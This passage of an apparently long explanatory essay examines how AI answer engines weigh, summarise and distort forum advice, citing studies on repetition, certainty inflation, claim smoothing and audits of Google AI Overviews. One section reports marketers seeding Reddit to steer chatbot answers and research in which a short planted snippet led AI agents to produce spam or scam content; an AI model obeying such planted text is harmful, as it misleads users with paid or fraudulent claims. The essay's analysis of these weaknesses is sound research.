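Researchers tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Several of these families now include newer models, and none of the 13 is close to today's best. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Between two social media accounts, the models favoured the one with more followers.

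This ranking would often protect the beginner, because the health department's warning would outweigh a stranger's encouragement. It would be less helpful where a community knows more than the officials. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking is right for every context.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of the sources. When two social media accounts each supplied an identical table, every model preferred their version to the government's, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. The shift was still 30.0 points when both copies came from the same account. When a single copy came from two accounts jointly, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind it.

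Forum members often quote a mistake to correct it. The study didn't test such corrections, but its results raise the possibility that quoting an error gives it more weight. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better on one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

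The safest answer about an unfamiliar mushroom is often that nobody can tell from the information given. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models rarely chose it, even though the tables gave no way of knowing which of the other two was right. Real systems might do better, because these models had to pick an option without writing out any reasoning.

Schuster and colleagues gave both sides the same plain tables. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley varied how a source presented its claim. Each trial showed the model a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. One of them, an analyst, sometimes made a bare claim and sometimes described a plausible method. The method could come with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones, such as a margin of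 error far too small for the sample. In other trials, the analyst used technical jargon that didn't suit the task. The researchers then measured how far the model moved towards the analyst:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one example, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's margin of error "suspicious" but still estimated 52% to 55%, a score of between 0.82 and 0.91.

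This was typical of the trials in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Unsupported claims and unsuitable jargon had little effect, but the analyst gained almost as much trust from impossible statistics as from valid ones.

| Model | Reliance with valid statistics | Reliance with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
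| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

All six are newer than the models in *Whose Facts Win?*, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. When the researchers asked for a review of the retention claim on its own, every model identified the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time. So the models could spot the flaw but mostly failed to act on it when they combined sources. The evidence for this is weaker in the advertising case, where the models rarely found the flaw even in a separate review.

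Pradhan and Goley also tried giving the models a list of the exact statistical checks to make. They say this produced "blanket skepticism", because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging for GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell by 0.22 with impossible statistics and by only 0.04 with valid ones.

The analyst's presentation seemed to matter less when other sources agreed with the analyst. This is partly due to the measure, because agreement moves the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure. But when the researchers traced the process inside Qwen 32B, they also found that the analyst's wording had less influence as more sources agreed.

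In one study, models favoured a repeated claim over one from a government agency. In the other, they favoured a single analyst over three other sources, so they don't simply follow the majority. They gave weight to repetition and to an analytical style, both of which are easy to fake. The forager's reply has neither, and resembles the analyst's claim without the analysis, because the forager had no need to explain to other members how to identify the mushroom. If models treat advice the same way, they might prefer a long, methodical post from someone who misidentified the species.

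### Whether models recognise what a community values

A model might make up for some of these losses if it could tell which comments a forum's members would approve of. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums, including ones for legal advice, personal finance and home repairs. Half the comments scored in the top 5% for their forum, and half scored below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between made the two groups easier to tell apart.

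The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some models received only a prompt, while others had further training on comments from these forums. Each model was given the comment alone, then with the forum's name and description, and then with the comment it replied to as well.

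| Model | Comment alone | With forum | With forum and previous comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The previous comment helped the trained models much more than the forum's name and description did. When a system cuts threads into separate passages, labelling each passage with the forum's name may therefore not make up for the missing conversation.

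The best result, 0.74, came from ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained separately for each forum. They emphasise this local training, but a single ModernBERT trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73. Training on examples of what members liked seems to have mattered more than training a separate model for each forum.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the prompted models. They output only "high" or "low", whereas ModernBERT produced graded scores, which usually give a better AUROC. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the trained Gemma and Qwen models also output one-word labels and still beat the prompted ones. OpenAI has released much stronger models than the three tested, and those might do better.

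When given a simple prompt, the general models missed over 80% of the comments that members had rated highly. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. A model might undervalue a short reply such as "That one is fine, cook it well".

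Upvotes measure approval, though, and a popular comment can still be dangerous. Votes would have favoured the sensible comment about too much sauce in the pizza thread, but they could favour the most harmful advice in a forum that encourages eating disorders. The comments in the study also date from 2016 and 2017, and the study tested only recognition, so its results can't establish how an answer engine would use votes if it had them.

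### Sellers who write for answer engines

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for uses that regulators have not approved. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators said they acted because sellers were flooding the forum to influence chatbots' answers. Enthusiasm for peptides and a surge of AI-written posts had added to the pressure.

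Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit’s r/biohackers* (2026) describes how marketing agencies pay real people to post and use old accounts that look like ordinary members' to mention brands in popular threads. These tactics fit what is known about how AI systems retrieve and weigh posts. A popular thread may be easier for a search to find, an established account looks more credible, and several accounts can repeat the same claim. A seller might not need several accounts, since the models in *Whose Facts Win?* shifted towards repeated text even when both copies came from one account. A model that receives only one passage also can't check the account's history for patterns, as moderators can.

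The moderators' account is good evidence of what the sellers were trying to do, but it doesn't show how often an answer engine repeated their claims. Koebler later reported research that suggests the method can work, in which a 13-word snippet on a site such as Reddit could get AI agents to produce spam or scam content fairly consistently. The August drop in citations may since have made Reddit less attractive to anyone trying to influence ChatGPT.

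TechSpot reports that r/biohackers now limits discussion of peptides and hormone therapy to weekly threads. This gives sellers fewer places to post, but a weekly thread has one general title for many different questions, so it may match a narrow search poorly. An honest member's warning about a bad reaction could then be harder for an answer engine to find than a seller's own website.

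## What is removed when posts are summarised and merged

Even if a retrieval system finds every post in a forum thread, the model still has to reduce them to a few sentences. In doing so, it may remove the information that kept the advice safe along with the small talk.

### Five posts in two sentences

In this invented thread, the experienced forager gives the same reply as before, but other members answer too.

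| Post | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newcomer | Found this under an oak near the village. Photos of the cap, gills and stem attached. Can I eat it? |
| 2 | Experienced forager | That one is fine, cook it well. |
| 3 | Regular member | I've eaten these every autumn for ten years, but only from the one wood I know. |
| 4 | Another regular | They made me ill for two days. Never again. |
| 5 | Local expert, next morning | Please wait. There's a poisonous lookalike round here and these photos can't rule it out. Bring it to the club and we'll check. |

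The forager was too hasty, but the thread still protects the newcomer, provided they see the last post before they cook. Now someone in another country asks an answer engine whether the species is edible, and it replies:

> Yes, this mushroom is safe to eat if you cook it well. Foragers have enjoyed it for years, although it can cause mild stomach upset in some people.

The member who wrote post 3 ate the mushroom only when it came from one wood they knew. The answer omits this, so it has *dropped a qualifier*. It keeps "cook it well", perhaps because that looks like an instruction rather than a personal detail.

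The summary also turns the post from a personal report into a general claim. It attributes one person's ten years of experience to "foragers", and a reader might imagine hundreds of them.

The answer leaves out the correction in post 5. This omission is the most likely to kill someone, because nothing in the answer suggests that a lookalike exists.

Posts 2 and 4 disagree, but the answer replaces their reports with an average. "Mild stomach upset in some people" is somewhere between "fine" and "ill for two days", but nobody in the thread reported it.

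Finally, the answer merges *several replies into one*. Four people with different experience replied with different degrees of confidence, but the answer begins with "Yes". The reader can't tell that the "yes" came from someone looking at photographs of a different mushroom, or that the local expert asked the newcomer to wait.

A short answer leaves things out but can still keep what the reader most needs, so length isn't really the problem. Two sentences are enough to say that one forager eats this mushroom and another was ill for two days, and that it has a poisonous lookalike, so somebody should check it in person.

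An invented thread can't show how often such losses happen. Researchers have measured some of them, mostly in summaries of scientific and medical writing.

### From one result to a general rule

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles.

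They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a finding about certain people into a *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "parental warmth is protective". It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample seems to hold now. Or it can turn a description into a recommendation. They counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained at least one of these features and the original contained none.

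One original conclusion was that a diabetes drug had controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omitted the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

The results for the newer models come from 100 medical abstracts. The second column gives the rate when the researchers asked for a summary, and the third when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

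| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

These figures understate the problem a little because 20 of the abstracts already had general conclusions, so no model could broaden more than 80%. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the other 80. Its predecessor, LLaMA 2, did better. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 improved on ChatGPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

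Asking for accuracy made general conclusions more likely in every newer model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds of one across all the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. A simpler explanation is that the instruction didn't mention scope, and a model may not treat "is effective" as an inaccurate version of "was effective in this trial".

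People exaggerate research too, so the researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists. University press officers might have generalised at least as often as the models.

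Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of scientific papers, not forum threads. The tendency to broaden claims could well carry over to posts like "I've eaten these for ten years", which, like a trial result, describes what happened to particular people in the past. Forum posts may even be easier to broaden, because their limits are often passing mentions of a particular wood or season rather than a stated sample.

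The method of counting overgeneralisations would work less well on posts. It treats the present tense and recommendations as signs of a general conclusion, and the forager's reply, "that one is fine, cook it well", has both. The reply would probably count as general already, so a summary that applied it to the whole species would not be counted as an overgeneralisation.

One possible cause is that models overrate general statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific generics more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not.

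### From "may" to "is"

A summary can make a claim sound more certain without changing its scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a scan, but the model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without telling it which was the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. People often disagreed about certainty, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

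Models changed the level of certainty in 12.5% to 75% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Changes were most common when models were asked for a sentence in the style of *The New York Times*. Journalists changed the certainty in about 24% of their news versions of the same findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, although the journalists were not following the same instructions.

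Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news sentences, compared with 75% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did slightly worse than the smallest. Three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the average for news from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, but models still got individual sentences wrong.

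Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Forum advice could go through a similar chain of paraphrases if somebody posts an AI system's answer online and another system summarises it.

The two studies differ on whether it helps to lower a model's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer general conclusions, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. They measured different things in different models, so both may be right.

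Belem and colleagues also found less distortion in the radiology sentences than in the scientific ones. They suggest that a model has no prior information about a particular patient, so it is less likely to substitute a familiar, more confident phrase. If that is right, a post about one person's mushroom or illness might be distorted less than a general claim. But people usually ask an answer engine about the species rather than the original poster's mushroom, and the model may have plenty of familiar phrases about the species.

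Forum members also hedge less formally than scientists, writing "I reckon" or "probably" more often than "the evidence suggests". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when models shortened the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, they tended to remove conversational hedges and keep more of the formal ones. Spoken Japanese differs from the written English of a forum, but this is the closest evidence on what happens to forum members' hedges.

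### Late corrections and smoothed disagreements

A correction comes after the mistake, so summaries may be more likely to omit it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models' summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the end. The difference is small, and the texts included product reviews and news interviews. This bias towards the beginning might occasionally lead a summary to omit a thread's last post, but it seems too weak to explain why most corrections are lost.

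Models also tend to settle disagreements that the sources leave open. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, a study of AI systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of them support it, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify a conclusion that strong or broad.

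Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, a model searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, then searches again for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge model uses both sets of evidence to score the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers regard a score of 3 or above as materially misleading.

These are the results for one of their four sets of questions, which was about AI research.

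| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample of the claims gave at least 3 to only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or above. Even so, the problem clearly persists in these systems, which are much newer than those in the study of scientific summaries.

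In some of the smoothed claims, the systems joined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. The same can happen when forum posts are merged. In the invented thread, "that one is fine" refers to the newcomer's mushroom, and "ten years" refers to mushrooms from another wood. A summary that combines the two remarks suggests that whatever mushrooms the reader has picked have a long record of safety.

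GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a correction further down the thread.

When the researchers gave the two models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had much less effect. This suggests that smoothing has at least two causes: objections may be missing from the text a model is given, and the model may leave out objections that are there.

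A limited search found no study that gives a model real forum threads and counts which qualifiers, corrections and objections remain in its answer. The old breast cancer mailing list could be a starting point, because doctors have already identified seven errors that its members corrected. Seven errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but enough to see whether the corrections usually disappear.

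### Three audits of AI Overviews

Audits of AI Overviews come closer to what the public reads because they examine finished answers, but they define a good answer in very different ways.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, put 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy to Google in April 2025. Google showed an AI overview for 84% of them. For about a third, it showed a *featured snippet*, a passage taken from a single web page and displayed prominently. The researchers counted any suggestion to consult a health professional as a medical safeguard, and found such safeguards in 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets.

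The 89% of overviews without a safeguard were not necessarily unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need one, and someone asking when babies start to smile probably doesn't need to be told to see a doctor. A safeguard also doesn't make an answer safe. If the invented mushroom answer included "consult an expert", the reader still wouldn't know about the lookalike.

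The snippets quote the source directly, which leaves little room for exaggeration, yet they had even fewer safeguards than the overviews. The source pages may have had none either, or the advice to see a doctor may have been in the next paragraph, outside the snippet.

When an overview and a snippet appeared together, they were inconsistent in about a third of cases. Most of the conflicts involved numbers, such as different time ranges. Others involved conditions, such as an age limit that only one of the answers gave. Both answers could have matched their own sources, but a parent who saw only the answer without the condition would not have known to check it.

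The second audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested whether the overviews matched their sources. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, it collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sport. A model split the overviews into individual claims and compared 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages. The model found support for 89.0% of the claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with a cited page or concerned points on which the cited pages contradicted each other, and 7.0% did not appear in the text. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

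Some of the apparent errors came from the method. For example, weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The researchers also did not collect pages from Reddit, Facebook and other social platforms, which are hard to download automatically, so the audit gives no direct evidence of how faithfully overviews repeat forum posts. Many of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited one of the missing pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported or conflicting claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

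In the third audit, Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations. Physicians had written a list of criteria, or *rubric*, for each question. An answer gains points for including what the physicians wanted and loses points for specific mistakes. The researchers entered the questions into Google in September 2026 and used GPT-4.1 to score the overviews.

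The overviews cited fewer than half of the pages that appeared in Google's top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on hospitals and public health services. Their sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page named a qualified author or disclosed its funding, but the differences were small.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is low partly because the rubrics were meant for longer answers. But even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for something missing and only 11% for something wrong. Where physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made that claim. The overviews did much better on emergencies, directing people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of cases.

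In this audit, 56.7% of cited statements had support, far below the 89.0% in the second audit. Its questions were longer and harder, and its checking was stricter. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited beside it, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* accepted support from any page that the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues also had to leave Reddit and Quora threads out of their comparison of sources because they could not retrieve those threads properly.

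### Faithful but unsafe

*Fidelity* is how closely an answer matches its source. Most of these studies measure some form of it, and a system that turns "may" into "is" does need fixing. But a faithful answer can be unsafe. If an answer engine quotes post 2 word for word, "That one is fine, cook it well", and links to the thread, a reader who has picked the lookalike could still die.

The measures would probably treat the two answers as follows.

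| Measure | The two-sentence answer | Post 2 quoted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusions (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Probably passes, since post 2 already counts as general | Passes |
| Raised certainty (Belem and colleagues) | May notice a stronger sentence, but not a missing post | Passes |
| Smoothing (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Notices posts 4 and 5 | Notices posts 4 and 5 |
| Advice to see a professional (Hu and colleagues) | Notices that there is none | Notices that there is none |
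| Support for each claim (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) | Mostly passes, apart from "mild" | Passes |
| Expert's rubric (Agnoli and colleagues) | Notices the missing lookalike, if the expert listed it | Notices the missing lookalike, if the expert listed it |

Claim checking examines only the statements in an answer, so it can find a false one but not a warning that the answer left out.

The search for smoothing does better because it covers the whole thread for objections, but it works only if somebody wrote one. In the original version of the forager's thread, safety depended on people looking at the photographs, and nobody had reason to object. A search of the text would find nothing that contradicts "that one is fine", yet the advice would still be dangerous for a reader with a different mushroom.

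An answer can also be safer because it departs from its sources. If the engine read only post 2 but added a warning about lookalikes that it had learned in training, a claim checker would mark the warning as unsupported. The health audit suggests that this can happen in practice, because it found no link between support and accuracy, though measurement errors could have hidden a modest one. Overviews that cited no sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness together, about the same as the 39.2% for those that cited sources.

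Rubrics come closest to measuring safety, because an expert starts from what a good answer needs, regardless of what the sources contain. But they still depend on what the expert assumes about the person asking. A mycologist writing a rubric for mushroom questions would surely include the poisonous lookalike, but might not think to include that a photograph isn't always enough to identify a mushroom, because everyone in the club already knows that.

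## Answering a reader whose circumstances are unknown

Members of a foraging forum can assume that anyone asking a question probably picks mushrooms already, and they can ask for any other details they need. An answer engine often has only one line of text, such as the name of a species and the word "edible". A student writing an essay or a parent whose child has just swallowed a mushroom could have typed that line.

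A forum's name supplies some background. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) turned Reddit posts about digital privacy and security into 450 questions for language models. The researchers had to add details that were obvious on the original forums. "How can I get my account back?" makes sense in a forum for the chat service Discord, but elsewhere it needs one more word to identify the account. They also kept only questions that a model could answer without asking for more information. Under these favourable conditions, 18 models averaged 82% of the available points, though one answer in ten scored below 65%.

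Adding a word to a search won't tell Google whether the reader can recognise a poisonous lookalike. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that AI overviews were more common for longer searches, appearing for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. But even ten words rarely leave room for the reader's experience, location and health.

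### The same answer for different people

*Context-blind evaluation* means judging whether an answer is safe without knowing anything about the person who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those judgements change when the evaluator knows about the person.

The researchers started with 2,700 Reddit posts from forums such as r/stopdrinking, r/agingparents and r/personalfinance. With the help of language models, they turned these into 48 general questions, half about health and half about money, and left out all personal details. One question was how to know whether drinking is becoming a problem if it feels normal. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. All three models now have successors.

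People with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Each profile gave 14 details, including age, savings, health and family situation.

OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely harm was, how severe it could be, and how well the answer guarded against it. It rated the answers once for an unspecified reader and again for readers with particular profiles.

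| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

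On this scale 5 means "safe", 4 "moderately safe" and 3 "somewhat unsafe". Without a profile of the reader, the answers scored about 5. They scored slightly higher for readers with few problems. Health answers fell to about 4 for readers of medium vulnerability, and both kinds of advice fell to about 3 for highly vulnerable readers.

One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer gives ordinary advice about eating less, moving more and tracking progress. The researchers warn that such tracking could trigger a relapse. The answer rightly advises anyone with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions. In a forum for people recovering from eating disorders, the same question would probably have worried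 other members before anyone answered it.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. When o3 had a profile, its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable readers and add one for readers with strong resources, but the instructions for the context-blind rating had no such rule. Up to one point of the two-point drop could come from this difference in instructions rather than from anything o3 noticed in the answers. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers.

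The study concerns vulnerability, which is different from lacking the knowledge that the advice assumes. Its 14 details include education and technical literacy but not experience of the subject. A healthy, wealthy beginner with plenty of friends would count as low-vulnerability but could still die from eating the wrong mushroom.

### What readers would say about themselves

Real users may give more information than these bare questions contained. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details from the profiles to each question, using two rankings to choose them. For each theme, such as debt or diet, ten professionals ranked the 14 details by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

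The extra details narrowed the gap between ratings made with and without a reader's profile, but didn't close it. With five details, the scores for highly vulnerable readers rose from about 3 to almost 4. With the details professionals considered most relevant, the gap fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for financial advice, and from just over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 for health advice. A small part of this narrowing may have come from a change in the context-blind ratings, because o3 could now read the details in the question.

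It made no significant difference whether professionals or users had chosen the details. The two groups' lists of the top five details had an average of 4.5 in common for health and 3.75 for finance. But the users were choosing from a list, so this overlap may not mean that people would mention what matters unprompted. A beginner who asks about a mushroom has no list, and may not realise that the tree it grew under is worth mentioning.

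The professionals didn't always agree with each other either. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the agreement between their rankings was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. On that second theme, their combined ranking put health fifth, while users put it first. So it isn't clear, even to professionals, which facts an answer about drug use most needs.

### Asking in private

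A question on a forum is public, so other members can object to the question as well as the answers. Claypool, the forager who criticised FungiFriend, told 404 Media that newcomers often ask whether a mushroom is edible, "which is not where you should start". An experienced member can say so and teach the newcomer to identify the mushroom first. In a private chat, nobody else sees the question, and a model that answers it directly leaves the beginner's approach uncorrected.

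Health surveys give some support to Claypool's view that beginners turn to a bot because they fear looking ignorant. In a March poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, 36% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. In a June survey of 3,488 American adults, reported in *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), Pew Research Center found that 18% used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

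Neither survey asked whether people were avoiding a forum. Most respondents may have been thinking of avoiding a doctor or their family, and a forum where members use invented names already offers some privacy. In any case, YouGov found that only 2% of Americans turn first to online forums or communities for health information, while 8% turn first to AI tools.

Claypool also said that nobody with any knowledge would rely on the AI, which is probably too strong. A June poll by KFF (2026) found that about three in ten American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation by education. However, general education is a poor measure of how much someone knows about mushrooms, and an experienced forager has less reason to ask a chatbot about them.

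Privacy also has a benefit. Someone too ashamed to ask other people about an illness or a drug may get an answer from an AI system, and that answer may be good.

### Few readers open the source

The privacy of an answer matters more because most readers don't go on to the thread, where they could see the objections. A 2025 Pew Research Center analysis covered the browsing of 900 American adults that March. They clicked a source in an AI Overview on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

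These differences don't prove that overviews reduce clicks, because Google shows overviews for particular kinds of search. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowing for the length and form of each query and for individual habits. The differences remained, but the researchers made no causal claim.

An experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since provided the missing evidence. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 Americans who installed a desktop browser extension. For two weeks, the extension hid AI Overviews from one randomly chosen group and left another group's searches unchanged.

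| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved much the same when Google produced no overview, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anything but the overviews. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page.

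In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, it comes to about three clicks per 100 searches. This is more than Pew Research Center's 1%, possibly because Pew counted only the first three links in each overview. By either figure, few people visit the pages an overview cites.

AI Overviews are only partly responsible for readers not visiting the source, since more than half of the searches in the experiment led to no outside website even when the overview was hidden. Across all American Google searches in the first four months of 2026, the proportion was 68%, according to a SparkToro analysis cited by UCLA Anderson Review. People who only want a shop's opening hours have no need to click, and these studies don't separate them from people deciding whether to eat something. Someone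 using a phone in the woods may be even less likely to reach the thread than the desktop users in the experiment, because an overview on a phone may not show any sources until the reader taps "Show more", as Chapekis and colleagues point out.

### Trust without much confidence

Survey results differ on how far people trust AI systems on health. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with only 18% of those who hadn't. But *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which only 33% of recent users trusted the health information they got from AI. Another 34% distrusted it, and the rest neither trusted nor distrusted it.

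Much of the disagreement may come from the questions. Someone with a lukewarm opinion could choose "a fair amount" in KFF's poll and "neither" in Gallup's. Only 4% of people in the Gallup survey expressed strong trust.

People may act on advice without trusting it much. In the same survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary. The survey also found that 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe, but this leaves out everyone who received unsafe advice and didn't recognise it.

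Some people who ask AI about their health have few alternatives. In KFF's March poll, 19% of AI health users said a major reason they used AI was that they couldn't afford a provider. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, the figure was 32%. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. These readers resemble the highly vulnerable profiles in *Safe for Whom?*, and they are less likely to have a doctor who could correct a bad answer.

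### Which parts of the harm calculation have evidence

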